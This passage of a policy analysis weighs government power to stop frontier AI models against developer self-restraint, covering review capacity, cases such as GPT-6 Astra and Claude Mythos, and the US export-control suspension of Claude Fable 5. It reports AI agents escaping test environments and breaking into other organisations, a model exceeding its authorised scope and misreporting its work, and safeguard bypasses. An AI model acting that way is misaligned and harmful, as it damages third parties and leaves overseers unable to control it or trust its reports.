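Some invented numbers show how quickly a small agency could fall behind. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year, and each review takes one team 30 days. The average number of reviews under way at once would be:

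20 × 30/365 ≈ 1.6

If submissions arrive at random, an agency with two review teams would be overloaded about 23 per cent of the time, because more than two models would need review at once. With four teams, it would be overloaded less than 3 per cent of the time. Real releases would probably cluster more than random ones, because companies respond to each other's launches. When overloaded, an agency with a veto would have to make safe models wait or rush its reviews, and the cost of two spare teams looks small compared with either.

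### Political misuse and slow officials

The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) argues that pre-approval would lead companies to compete less on technical merit and more on their standing with regulators. It points to Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War over the limits Anthropic places on military use of its models. If the government could also have held up every commercial release, Anthropic would have found it much harder to refuse.

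This is a serious objection, and Anthropic's draft shows that the company takes it seriously. The draft would hold all models of equal capability to the same standard and forbid an agency to favour or punish a developer for reasons unrelated to its models' risks. It would also limit the agency to four areas of danger. But an agency with little discretion may be unable to act on a real danger, as the case of the foreign hackers showed.

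But the government can act against a model even if Congress passes no new law. It has already used an export law to make one company suspend access to a model. A statute with a public standard, an expiry date and a quick appeal could leave less room for political pressure than the current mix of voluntary reviews and powers written for other purposes, provided that Congress also limited the use of those powers. Otherwise, a president who lost in court under the new statute could use the export law instead.

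The Center for Data Innovation also objects that government reviews are slow, noting that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft for safety. A wait that long would amount to a ban on any AI model, since the model would be obsolete by the time it was approved. Amodei himself complains that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulators, and he wants faster approval for medicines that AI helps to discover. He defends the difference by arguing that he worries more about lost benefits with medicines and more about risks with frontier models. He would still need an AI regulator much faster than the ones he cites, and a legal time limit would help only if the agency had the staff to meet it.

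### Newcomers and false alarms

The worry about regulatory capture also applies to a government's power to stop a model. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4 per cent of revenue at a company earning $500 million, but only 0.1 per cent at one earning $20 billion. *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), an opinion column in The Blaze, adds that large companies can influence the standards more easily than new competitors can.

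Anthropic's proposal would exempt companies below its revenue and spending thresholds, which answers most of the complaint about small start-ups. The exemption does less for a company just above the thresholds, and it doesn't address large developers' influence over the rules. Anthropic wrote the proposal, and officials would probably rely on the largest developers for advice about how to test models. The exemption would also be a safety risk if training a dangerous model became cheap, because an exempt company could then train one. Anthropic acknowledges this and suggests that a capability threshold might eventually make more sense than one based on training costs.

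The column also describes a false alarm. In 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, the company withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it for fake news and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive, and the predicted harm did not happen. The mistake did fairly little damage, partly because OpenAI could reverse its own decision, and it released the full model about nine months after announcing it. A government might find it harder to admit that it had stopped a harmless model. But later models have shown abilities that GPT-2 never had, so the episode supports Third Way's demand for temporary decisions more than it supports denying governments the power to stop a model.

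### Losing ground to China

InfoCom reports that President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up as an argument for lighter rules. Amodei shares the worry about authoritarian states and rejects an outright pause partly for that reason. He would also slow China down by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off its remote access to data centres, and protecting American models against theft. thezvi lists Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security as measures he supports in Congress.

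How long the United States can delay a model without falling behind China depends on the size of its lead. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead if American progress stopped completely during it.

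Repeated waits would reduce a developer's lead by more than a single wait. Amodei's wait would restrict only the use of a new model to build its successors, so developers could still sell that model and do research with older ones. They would therefore lose less time than in a full stop. If two much more capable models a year each triggered a full stop of 60 to 90 days, developers would lose four to six months a year, and a lead of six to twelve months would disappear in one to three years.

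Chinese developers might slow down too, because some of their progress may come from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. They can't distil a model that nobody outside its developer can use. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, at least in the ability to push the frontier forward. Even so, an occasional stop for a particular danger is much easier to defend against the China objection than a wait that applies to every generation.

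### Open models that follow within months

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also complicate a government's power to stop a model. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so Amodei's six to twelve months is also a rough guide to when an open model might match an American one that the government had stopped, though it could be sooner for some abilities and later for others. A US agency could prevent an American company from publishing weights, but it could not remove copies of a foreign model that people around the world had already downloaded.

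A stop keeps that level of ability from attackers at most until the stop ends or a comparable open model appears, whichever comes first. If the open model is six months away, a 30-day stop delays attackers by at most one month and an indefinite stop by at most six. After those six months, an indefinite stop still keeps honest customers from using the American model, while attackers can use the open one, which no company monitors. The delay might be somewhat longer if the open model's developer was relying on distillation.

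Those months would be more useful against some dangers than others. They could help a great deal against cyberattacks, because software makers can use the stopped model to find and repair weaknesses before criminals have anything similar. This only works if defenders have access to the model during the stop, as both Third Way and the executive order envisage. Anthropic notes that biological defences such as disease surveillance and stockpiles take years to build, so a six-month stop would help mainly if preparations had started long before.

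The open-model objection is weaker when the danger is that a developer might lose control of its own system. Stopping that system prevents that accident, whatever anyone else releases later. But the company that builds the next comparable model will face the same danger, possibly in a country where the agency has no authority.

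## Have developers applied the consequence when it cost them?

The case for letting a government stop a model is weaker if developers reliably hold back their own models. Supporters of self-enforcement can point to several occasions in 2025 and 2026 when Anthropic and OpenAI did this, but some are stronger evidence than others. The strongest evidence would be a company following its framework at serious expense after finding that a model had crossed a threshold, or might have. A company that adds a filter and launches on schedule has kept its word at little cost. Delaying a model for reasons outside the framework is cautious, but it doesn't show whether the framework binds the company.

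### The precautions of 2025

Anthropic faced a mild version of this problem in February 2025, just before it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which cites Bloomberg's reporting, members of the safety team warned Dario Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He postponed the launch for more tests. After almost a week, staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision painful.

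The model did not reach ASL-3, the stricter safety level. If it had, Anthropic's policy would have required the company to protect the model better and block dangerous answers. If Anthropic could not do that at once, it would have had to weaken the model deliberately or postpone it further.

Three months later, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached that level. It released the model on 22 May 2025 with filters against a narrow class of weapons questions and tighter protection against theft of the weights. Eight days earlier, it had revised its policy so that the stricter security standard no longer had to cover certain attacks by insiders. The change may have been realistic, since few companies can stop a skilled spy on their own staff, but Anthropic relaxed part of the standard just before it had to meet it.

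OpenAI reached a similar finding in July about ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. The company had no definitive proof that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High in biology. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates OpenAI's preparations to June 2025, when the company set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts.

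Both companies had safeguards ready before release, as their frameworks required, and neither appears to have announced a delay as a result. The filters used computing power and blocked some harmless biology questions, and the companies also had to do security work. A company determined to avoid these burdens could have read the doubtful test results in its own favour, so the two cases are some evidence that developers will apply the consequence when it is inconvenient. They don't show what either company would have done if the product had been finished before the safeguards were ready.

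### Two models for selected users

In December 2025 OpenAI also warned publicly that its next models would probably reach the High level for cyber capabilities, partly because they could work alone for longer, as reported in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Two months later it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High and released it, in the launch that the Midas Project disputed.

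Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software, and did not sell it to the general public. A safer version of Mythos followed in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, described that release as "deliberately more conservative". (Anthropic also suspended a model called Fable 5 that month, but on the government's orders, so the suspension is no evidence of self-restraint.)

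For about two months, Anthropic gave up most of the sales it could have made from its most capable model, a larger sacrifice than any in 2025. But its policy had thresholds for weapons and automated AI research and none for cyberattacks, so the company appears to have restricted Mythos Preview by choice. Supporters of self-enforcement can fairly reply that a good developer should act on dangers its framework doesn't cover. However, the next developer in that position could sell its model without breaking any rule.

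Google's case is harder to interpret. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 with restricted initial access. A company might restrict access because it determined that a model had crossed a capability threshold, because it is short of computing power, or because it wants a small group of customers to find faults first. Unless Google ties the restrictions to a finding under its framework, they are weak evidence that the framework affects its releases.

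### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the fullest case, though part of the slowdown was unrelated to a threshold. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped its frontier models from running code or using tools with internet access in its research clusters. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided project by project what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, which it later said was to harden its training systems. The pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had played no part in the attack.

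On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities, and it announced this the next day. It tightened the isolation of test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

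The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards during development for a model that has reached Critical or that the company forecasts will reach it. The August measures fit that rule well. It is less clear whether the framework's order to halt development at Critical also applied. OpenAI paused the work that fell short and let the rest continue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* emphasised that the company had not yet classified Astra as Critical, so OpenAI could argue that the halt did not apply. A stricter reader would say that a company unable to rule out the highest level of danger should halt development until it has classified the model.

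The slowdown has some outside confirmation. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release. Earlier in the week of OpenAI's announcement, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, gave a matching account at the Black Hat security conference, saying the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security.

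Axios thought OpenAI's commitment to slow its next model could be the first time a frontier developer had done this over cyber concerns. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, was more sceptical. OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the preceding three weeks, though the company had deliberately lowered the safeguards. A finding is late if it comes after the company has lost control of weaker models, even if the company then acts on it.

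On 18 August, many of the Astra projects and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either. It restarted the run on 28 August.

OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, and the evidence was strong. When expert testers had the model attack a hardened web browser and operating system, it found previously unknown flaws in both, broke out of the browser's protective sandbox, and gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. In a separate test on recently disclosed browser flaws, Astra found two more that nobody had reported and used them in its attack.

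In the same post, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release. The first customers began receiving the model on 3 September. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them later to defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI announced the Critical finding and the decision that Astra could go ahead on the same day, four days after restarting its largest training run. Any halt that the formal finding required was over by the time the public heard of it. OpenAI slowed down in the weeks before it was certain, which is safer than waiting for certainty. But this also allows a developer to finish its safeguards before making the formal finding, and outsiders cannot tell whether the halt rule ever constrained it.

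They cannot easily judge the safeguards either. The framework's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the text sets no level of assurance and so isn't much of a commitment. OpenAI did report that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task, Sol tried to do so 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI had not published a standard for Critical models by which to judge whether 91.5 per cent is enough, given that other filters would catch some of the remaining requests.

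OpenAI also did not identify who decided. The framework leaves the decision to the chief executive or a designee, but in its three posts on Astra that August and September, OpenAI referred to the decision-maker only as "we" and did not mention the board committee that can halt a release.

OpenAI made real sacrifices, though outsiders can't measure the total. It lost research time. It also accepted that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, and would prevent some agencies and businesses from repairing their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). But 27 days after admitting that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI was supplying it to customers. Outsiders can't tell how long OpenAI delayed the launch, because it had never announced a launch date.

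The Astra case is still the best evidence that a developer will apply its own consequence. OpenAI acted publicly while still in doubt, at some expense and broadly in line with its framework. But it did so a few weeks after its agents attacked another company, when reporters and politicians were watching closely and it needed better security anyway. A developer with the same test results and no recent scandal might behave differently.

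### Restraint without a threshold

OpenAI held back Astra's successor for another reason. On 28 September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said that a model that persists when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but may also be more inclined to do things that nobody permitted.

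Jain cited no capability threshold. OpenAI's framework might have required the decision anyway, because a Critical model needs safeguards against acting on its own as well as against misuse, and GPT-6.1 was presumably at least as capable as Astra. If it did, OpenAI missed a chance to show the framework working. If it didn't, OpenAI stopped a model that the framework would have allowed, which is reassuring about Jain's team but is little evidence of how well the rules work.

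OpenAI delayed a new model over security concerns raised by its own researchers, Beaumont reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. It announced the delay a day before its annual conference for software developers, where a new model would have been welcome. AI executives were also meeting President Trump the next day to discuss safety, when an example of restraint was useful. The previous week, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions. It promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, which left OpenAI to decide when that condition was met.

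On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, and not to a release, as some headlines said. Anthropic separately postponed the general release of some frontier models, with no fixed date, until it could better detect and prevent misuse. Scripps News reports that Amodei called the setbacks costly and that Anthropic had continued to update its Mythos and Fable models in recent months.

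Amodei said Anthropic delayed training because it wanted higher standards, not because of any incident. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic is using the time to move well over 100 technical staff into security, alignment and monitoring. It has also set up restricted computing systems to protect its most sensitive weights and repaired more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continue. Amodei may extend the delay if Anthropic is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

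Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few" means three, the six weeks Anthropic has given up are about half of a typical lead. WPXI reports that METR, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic gives up about as much progress in six weeks now as it would have in twelve weeks then.

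Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, only eleven days after it listed on the stock market. The company was worth about $1.3 trillion, so the gain was around $200 billion. One day's price can't establish why people bought, and a company can lose sales while its shares rise. But the case doesn't test whether Anthropic would hold back a model against its shareholders' wishes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company also faced growing criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally, which gave it another reason to act.

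Anthropic also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances its capabilities, it will not use that model for research on future models. Safety work is exempt and can begin once the company has approved the model for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He presents Anthropic's shorter wait as an experiment, and the company can end it at any time.

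No threshold determination led to this delay, and Anthropic's current policy did not require it. The company slowed down alone nine months after dropping its pledge to pause alone. The pledge would still have been useful, because outsiders would have known when Anthropic had to stop and what it had to do before continuing, whereas Anthropic chose both the start and the length of this delay.

Anthropic has shown restraint since before it had a policy that called for it. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Amodei decided in the summer of 2022 not to release the first version of Claude because he feared starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, which may make it the most expensive act of restraint on record.

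### The cases compared

| Case | Determination | Consequence | Duration | Who decided | Did the framework require it? | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Below ASL-3, after extra tests | Delay of launch | Almost a week | Amodei | It required testing; the length was Amodei's choice | No; the press reported it about three months later |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out the weapons threshold | Filters and stronger security at launch | No end date | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the policy | Yes, while the doubt lasted | Partly; users can probe filters but not security |
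| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High in biology, as a precaution | Filters and stronger security at launch | No end date | Chief executive or designee, under the framework | Yes, once OpenAI treated it as High | Partly, for the same reason |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No formal cyber threshold | Access for selected organisations only | About two months, until a safer version | Anthropic | Apparently not | That the public lacked access, but not how partners used it |
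| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | "Cannot rule out" Critical, then Critical | Pause of some work, later release, restricted cyber features | 27 days from doubt to rollout; the restrictions outlasted it | OpenAI; no individual named | Safeguards, yes; a full halt, arguably | A White House official confirmed the plan to delay, but not its length |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | None cited | No release | No end date | OpenAI, after its researchers raised concerns | Possibly, but OpenAI did not claim so | That OpenAI held the model back, but not the test results |
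| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | No clear link to one | Restricted initial access | Unclear | Google | Unclear | Only that access was limited |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | None | Later start to pretraining | At least six weeks | Anthropic | No | METR's staff inside the company probably could |
| Anthropic's waiting rule, November 2026 | None | No use in research on future models, except safety work | 14 days per model | Anthropic | No | METR's staff probably could |

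Where a framework clearly required the consequence, as with Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, the company released the product with safeguards and no announced delay. Companies made most of their larger sacrifices where no rule required them. Astra is the exception, though OpenAI could dispute whether it had to halt. This pattern suggests that the people running these companies are willing to make sacrifices for safety at times, but it doesn't show whether they would do so because a framework required it.

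### Evidence on the other side

A company may announce restraint while weakening the staff or rules needed to carry it out. The *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI disputes this, but according to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), both sides accept that senior staff in separate groups now handle biological and cyber risks. OpenAI adds that these leaders all report to Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and the newspaper has not withdrawn its report.

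About a week after the change, OpenAI found that Astra might be Critical, and in September it held back GPT-6.1. Both count against the worst interpretation of the change. Constantin's more lasting worry is that no single team now assesses all the risks together. Some dangers come from a combination of abilities, such as hacking skill and the ability to work alone in the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. If Jain's office combines the separate assessments, little may have changed.

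OpenAI's changes to its framework are a stronger reason for doubt. Axios reported in August that most of the text dated from 2023, so a rewrite was due, but OpenAI released Astra before finishing the rewrite.

OpenAI also shortened its list of dangers in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI reasoned that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it could address the problem through bans on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. That reasoning may be right, but without a persuasion threshold, no OpenAI model can trigger a consequence for being too persuasive.

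Some developers have released models without first publishing the evidence that would show whether a consequence was due. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April with no such report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report in August. A late or missing report does not prove that a developer ignored a dangerous result, and all of these models may have been below every threshold. But customers had to take that on trust in the weeks after release, when a warning would have been most useful. A large developer that did the same now would risk a fine in California, where SB 53 requires a summary of the risk assessments by the time of release.

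### The cases nobody hears about

A developer that holds back a model has every reason to announce it. If it finds a worrying result and carries on, it has every reason to keep quiet. The public record will therefore contain too many cases of restraint, and nobody knows by how much. Some invented numbers show how badly this can mislead. Suppose that developers' models cross a threshold 20 times:

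- In one world, developers apply the consequence 10 times and ignore it 10 times. The public learns of 8 of the good cases and 1 of the bad ones, so developers appear to have behaved well in 8 cases out of 9, or 89 per cent.
- In another, developers apply it 18 times and ignore it twice. The public learns of half of each, so developers appear to have behaved well in 9 cases out of 10, or 90 per cent.

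The records look almost identical, although developers ignored the rule five times as often in the first world. More announcements of the same kind would not help tell the two worlds apart. An outsider would need to know about all 20 crossings, or a random sample of them.

Developers can also hold back a model without the public knowing. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet delay became public only because Bloomberg reported it, and companies may have quietly abandoned other models. But the incidents of 2026 suggest that bad news takes longer to become public. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, by guessing passwords in one case and using credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google disclosed this on 18 September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic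 learned that Claude had broken into three organisations only when it reviewed 141,000 past test runs.

A missed threshold is easier to overlook than a break-in because no victim notices it. A company that runs weak tests, or none, has no finding that its model crossed a threshold, so it has nothing to ignore or admit. Almost every case in the table comes from Anthropic or OpenAI, which test heavily and publish extensively. Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published framework in July 2026 and do not appear in the table.

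## What happened when the US government cut off two models

A government might use the power to stop a model badly, even if outsiders can't count on developers to hold back dangerous models. The United States has one full case to judge by. In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

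### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was the public version, with filters that pass risky requests to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to selected organisations for defensive work, as it had with Mythos Preview in April.

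The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said the administration first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. From that moment it needed a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. (Permanent residents did not count as foreign.)

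The letter did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans. But the rule applied at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A single question from a French student in Boston could have broken the rule, so Anthropic disabled both models for all users that night.

A second letter, on 26 June, let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable until 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown and one day after Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

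### What export-control law allows

The Commerce Department normally controls exports through published rules. An "is informed" letter lets the department skip this process and privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to limit sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

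The department doesn't have to warn the company, invite comments or publish the letter. The public could read this one only because Bloomberg printed it on 16 June. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that such letters also don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

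The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts most decisions made under it from the general federal law on agency procedure, including that law's rules on court review. A company therefore gets no hearing beforehand, and anyone who sues afterwards must rely on narrower arguments, such as that the department exceeded its powers.

That argument had some force here. The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The 2018 act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither obviously covers ordinary use, such as a dentist in Canada asking Fable 5 to draft a letter, and Mayer Brown found no precedent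 for using these grounds against every foreign person.

Much depends on whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works with the model's weights probably receives technology, while an ordinary user receives only answers. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

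The government could reply that a foreign company might use a model's answers to train a copy of it (distillation). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough. The deemed export rule excludes the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) treats the legal basis as more plausible, because some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might be controlled information. But the department's letter controlled the models, not particular answers.

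The order's legal basis was therefore strongest when applied to Anthropic's foreign engineers and weakest when applied to the public. Rozenshtein points out that those engineers might include the people Anthropic needed to fix the fault.

### Could other models do the same?

David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, made the government's case, saying that the bypass had enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accusing Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the argument more carefully. If officials believe that a bypass could give dangerous abilities to foreign users, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. This is a good argument for the first few days of a suspension, and it matches a developer's reasoning when it adds safeguards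 because it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that other public models could do the same things. It later tested this claim on several weaker models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them reproduced the most serious result in Amazon's report. If those tests were sound, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have used another model instead.

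Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. It also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. CAISI does not appear to have published anything that supports the order.

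Many security specialists sided with Anthropic. In an open letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, technology leaders complained that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable cyber abilities. If the danger came from what Amazon had demonstrated, those models needed restricting too. If it came from Fable 5's more advanced abilities, officials needed evidence that the bypass could give users access to them, and they have not published any. Officials may have had classified information, and a narrow bypass can be an early sign of a wider one.

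### A safeguard failure after release

The order responded to a reported safeguard failure, and nobody had newly determined that a model had crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic already considered the underlying model dangerous enough to warrant releasing it in two versions, and the classified cyber threshold planned under Executive Order 14409 was not due until August.

This makes it hard to compare the order with OpenAI's handling of Astra. OpenAI had several days of its own test results on an unreleased model. Commerce officials had another company's report about a product that the public was already using and could keep using while they deliberated. The case is good evidence of how officials behave in an emergency, but weak evidence of how they would judge test results before a launch.

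The case also exposes a gap in any law that only controls release, because a safeguard can fail after a model has passed every review. The US government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so a power that expired at release would have been useless by 12 June. But if a government can also act on safeguard failures, the law needs to define how serious a failure must be. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model impossible to trick. If that is right, a rule that required a recall after every bypass would remove every advanced model from the market.

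Anthropic has begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on four things:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people could find it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would score low on the proposal's first criterion. The proposal does not yet set a score at which a government should act, and the companies writing it would themselves face the recalls.

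### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the 30 June letter also cited Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and report them, disclose malicious activity involving either model, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models.

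Anthropic says it also promised designated officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It promised to provide government testers with technical staff and computing power. These promises go well beyond repairing Fable 5. The executive order had left early access voluntary, and Anthropic expanded its offer while the government was blocking its best products.

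The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or if circumstances change. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which other partners could regain access to Mythos 5.

Kessler's testimony suggests that the threat extends to other developers. Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's process. The government had already persuaded OpenAI to limit a release without sending it a letter. At the administration's request, the company restricted the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported on 27 June in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared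 by U.S. for wider use*.

### Six tests of the order

Anthropic had called days earlier for the government to have the power to stop models, but it objected to how the government carried out this stop. Six tests help separate that objection from the company's interest in selling Fable 5.

| Test | The June order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Known trigger: could a developer tell in advance what would lead to a stop? | No published rule covered bypassed safeguards | Failed |
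| Stated reasons: did the government explain its concern? | The letter cited legal powers but gave no details of the danger | Failed |
| Technical evidence: did the facts support the decision? | Amazon's report was real, but its seriousness is disputed and no government assessment is public | Partly met |
| Proportionate scope: did the order stop only what it needed to? | It covered both models and every foreign national | Failed at first; improved on 26 June |
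| Exit condition: did the company know what would end the stop? | Officials wanted their concerns addressed but published no standard | Partly met |
| Appeal: could someone independent review the decision quickly? | A lawsuit was possible, but no court appears to have ruled on the order | Failed in practice |

Of the government's failures, not giving reasons was the easiest to avoid. Officials could defend keeping the details from the public, since a description of the bypass might help attackers. They had much less reason to leave those details out of a private letter to the only company that could repair the safeguards.

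The order's scope was harder to get right, because a determined foreign attacker could have evaded a country-based block by posing as an American. But the reported bypass concerned Fable 5's filters, and the order also cut off Mythos 5 for organisations that Anthropic had already vetted. About 200 firms had this vetted access to Mythos in early June. The government took two weeks to restore access for some of them.

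William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, argues in *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the Washington think tank CSIS, that overly strict controls do longer-term harm. They encourage foreign buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop their own technology. He cites night-vision equipment and commercial satellites as earlier examples. But he also considers unregulated access to advanced AI dangerous, and warns that no technical fix is permanent. A government that lifts an order because of a new filter should therefore expect somebody to find a way past that filter too.

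The government's condition for lifting the restrictions changed during the dispute. On 12 June, an official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could do little to speed that up. Officials later told the company that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their concerns. The talks ended quickly, partly because both sides wanted them to, but the letter could have stayed in force for much longer.

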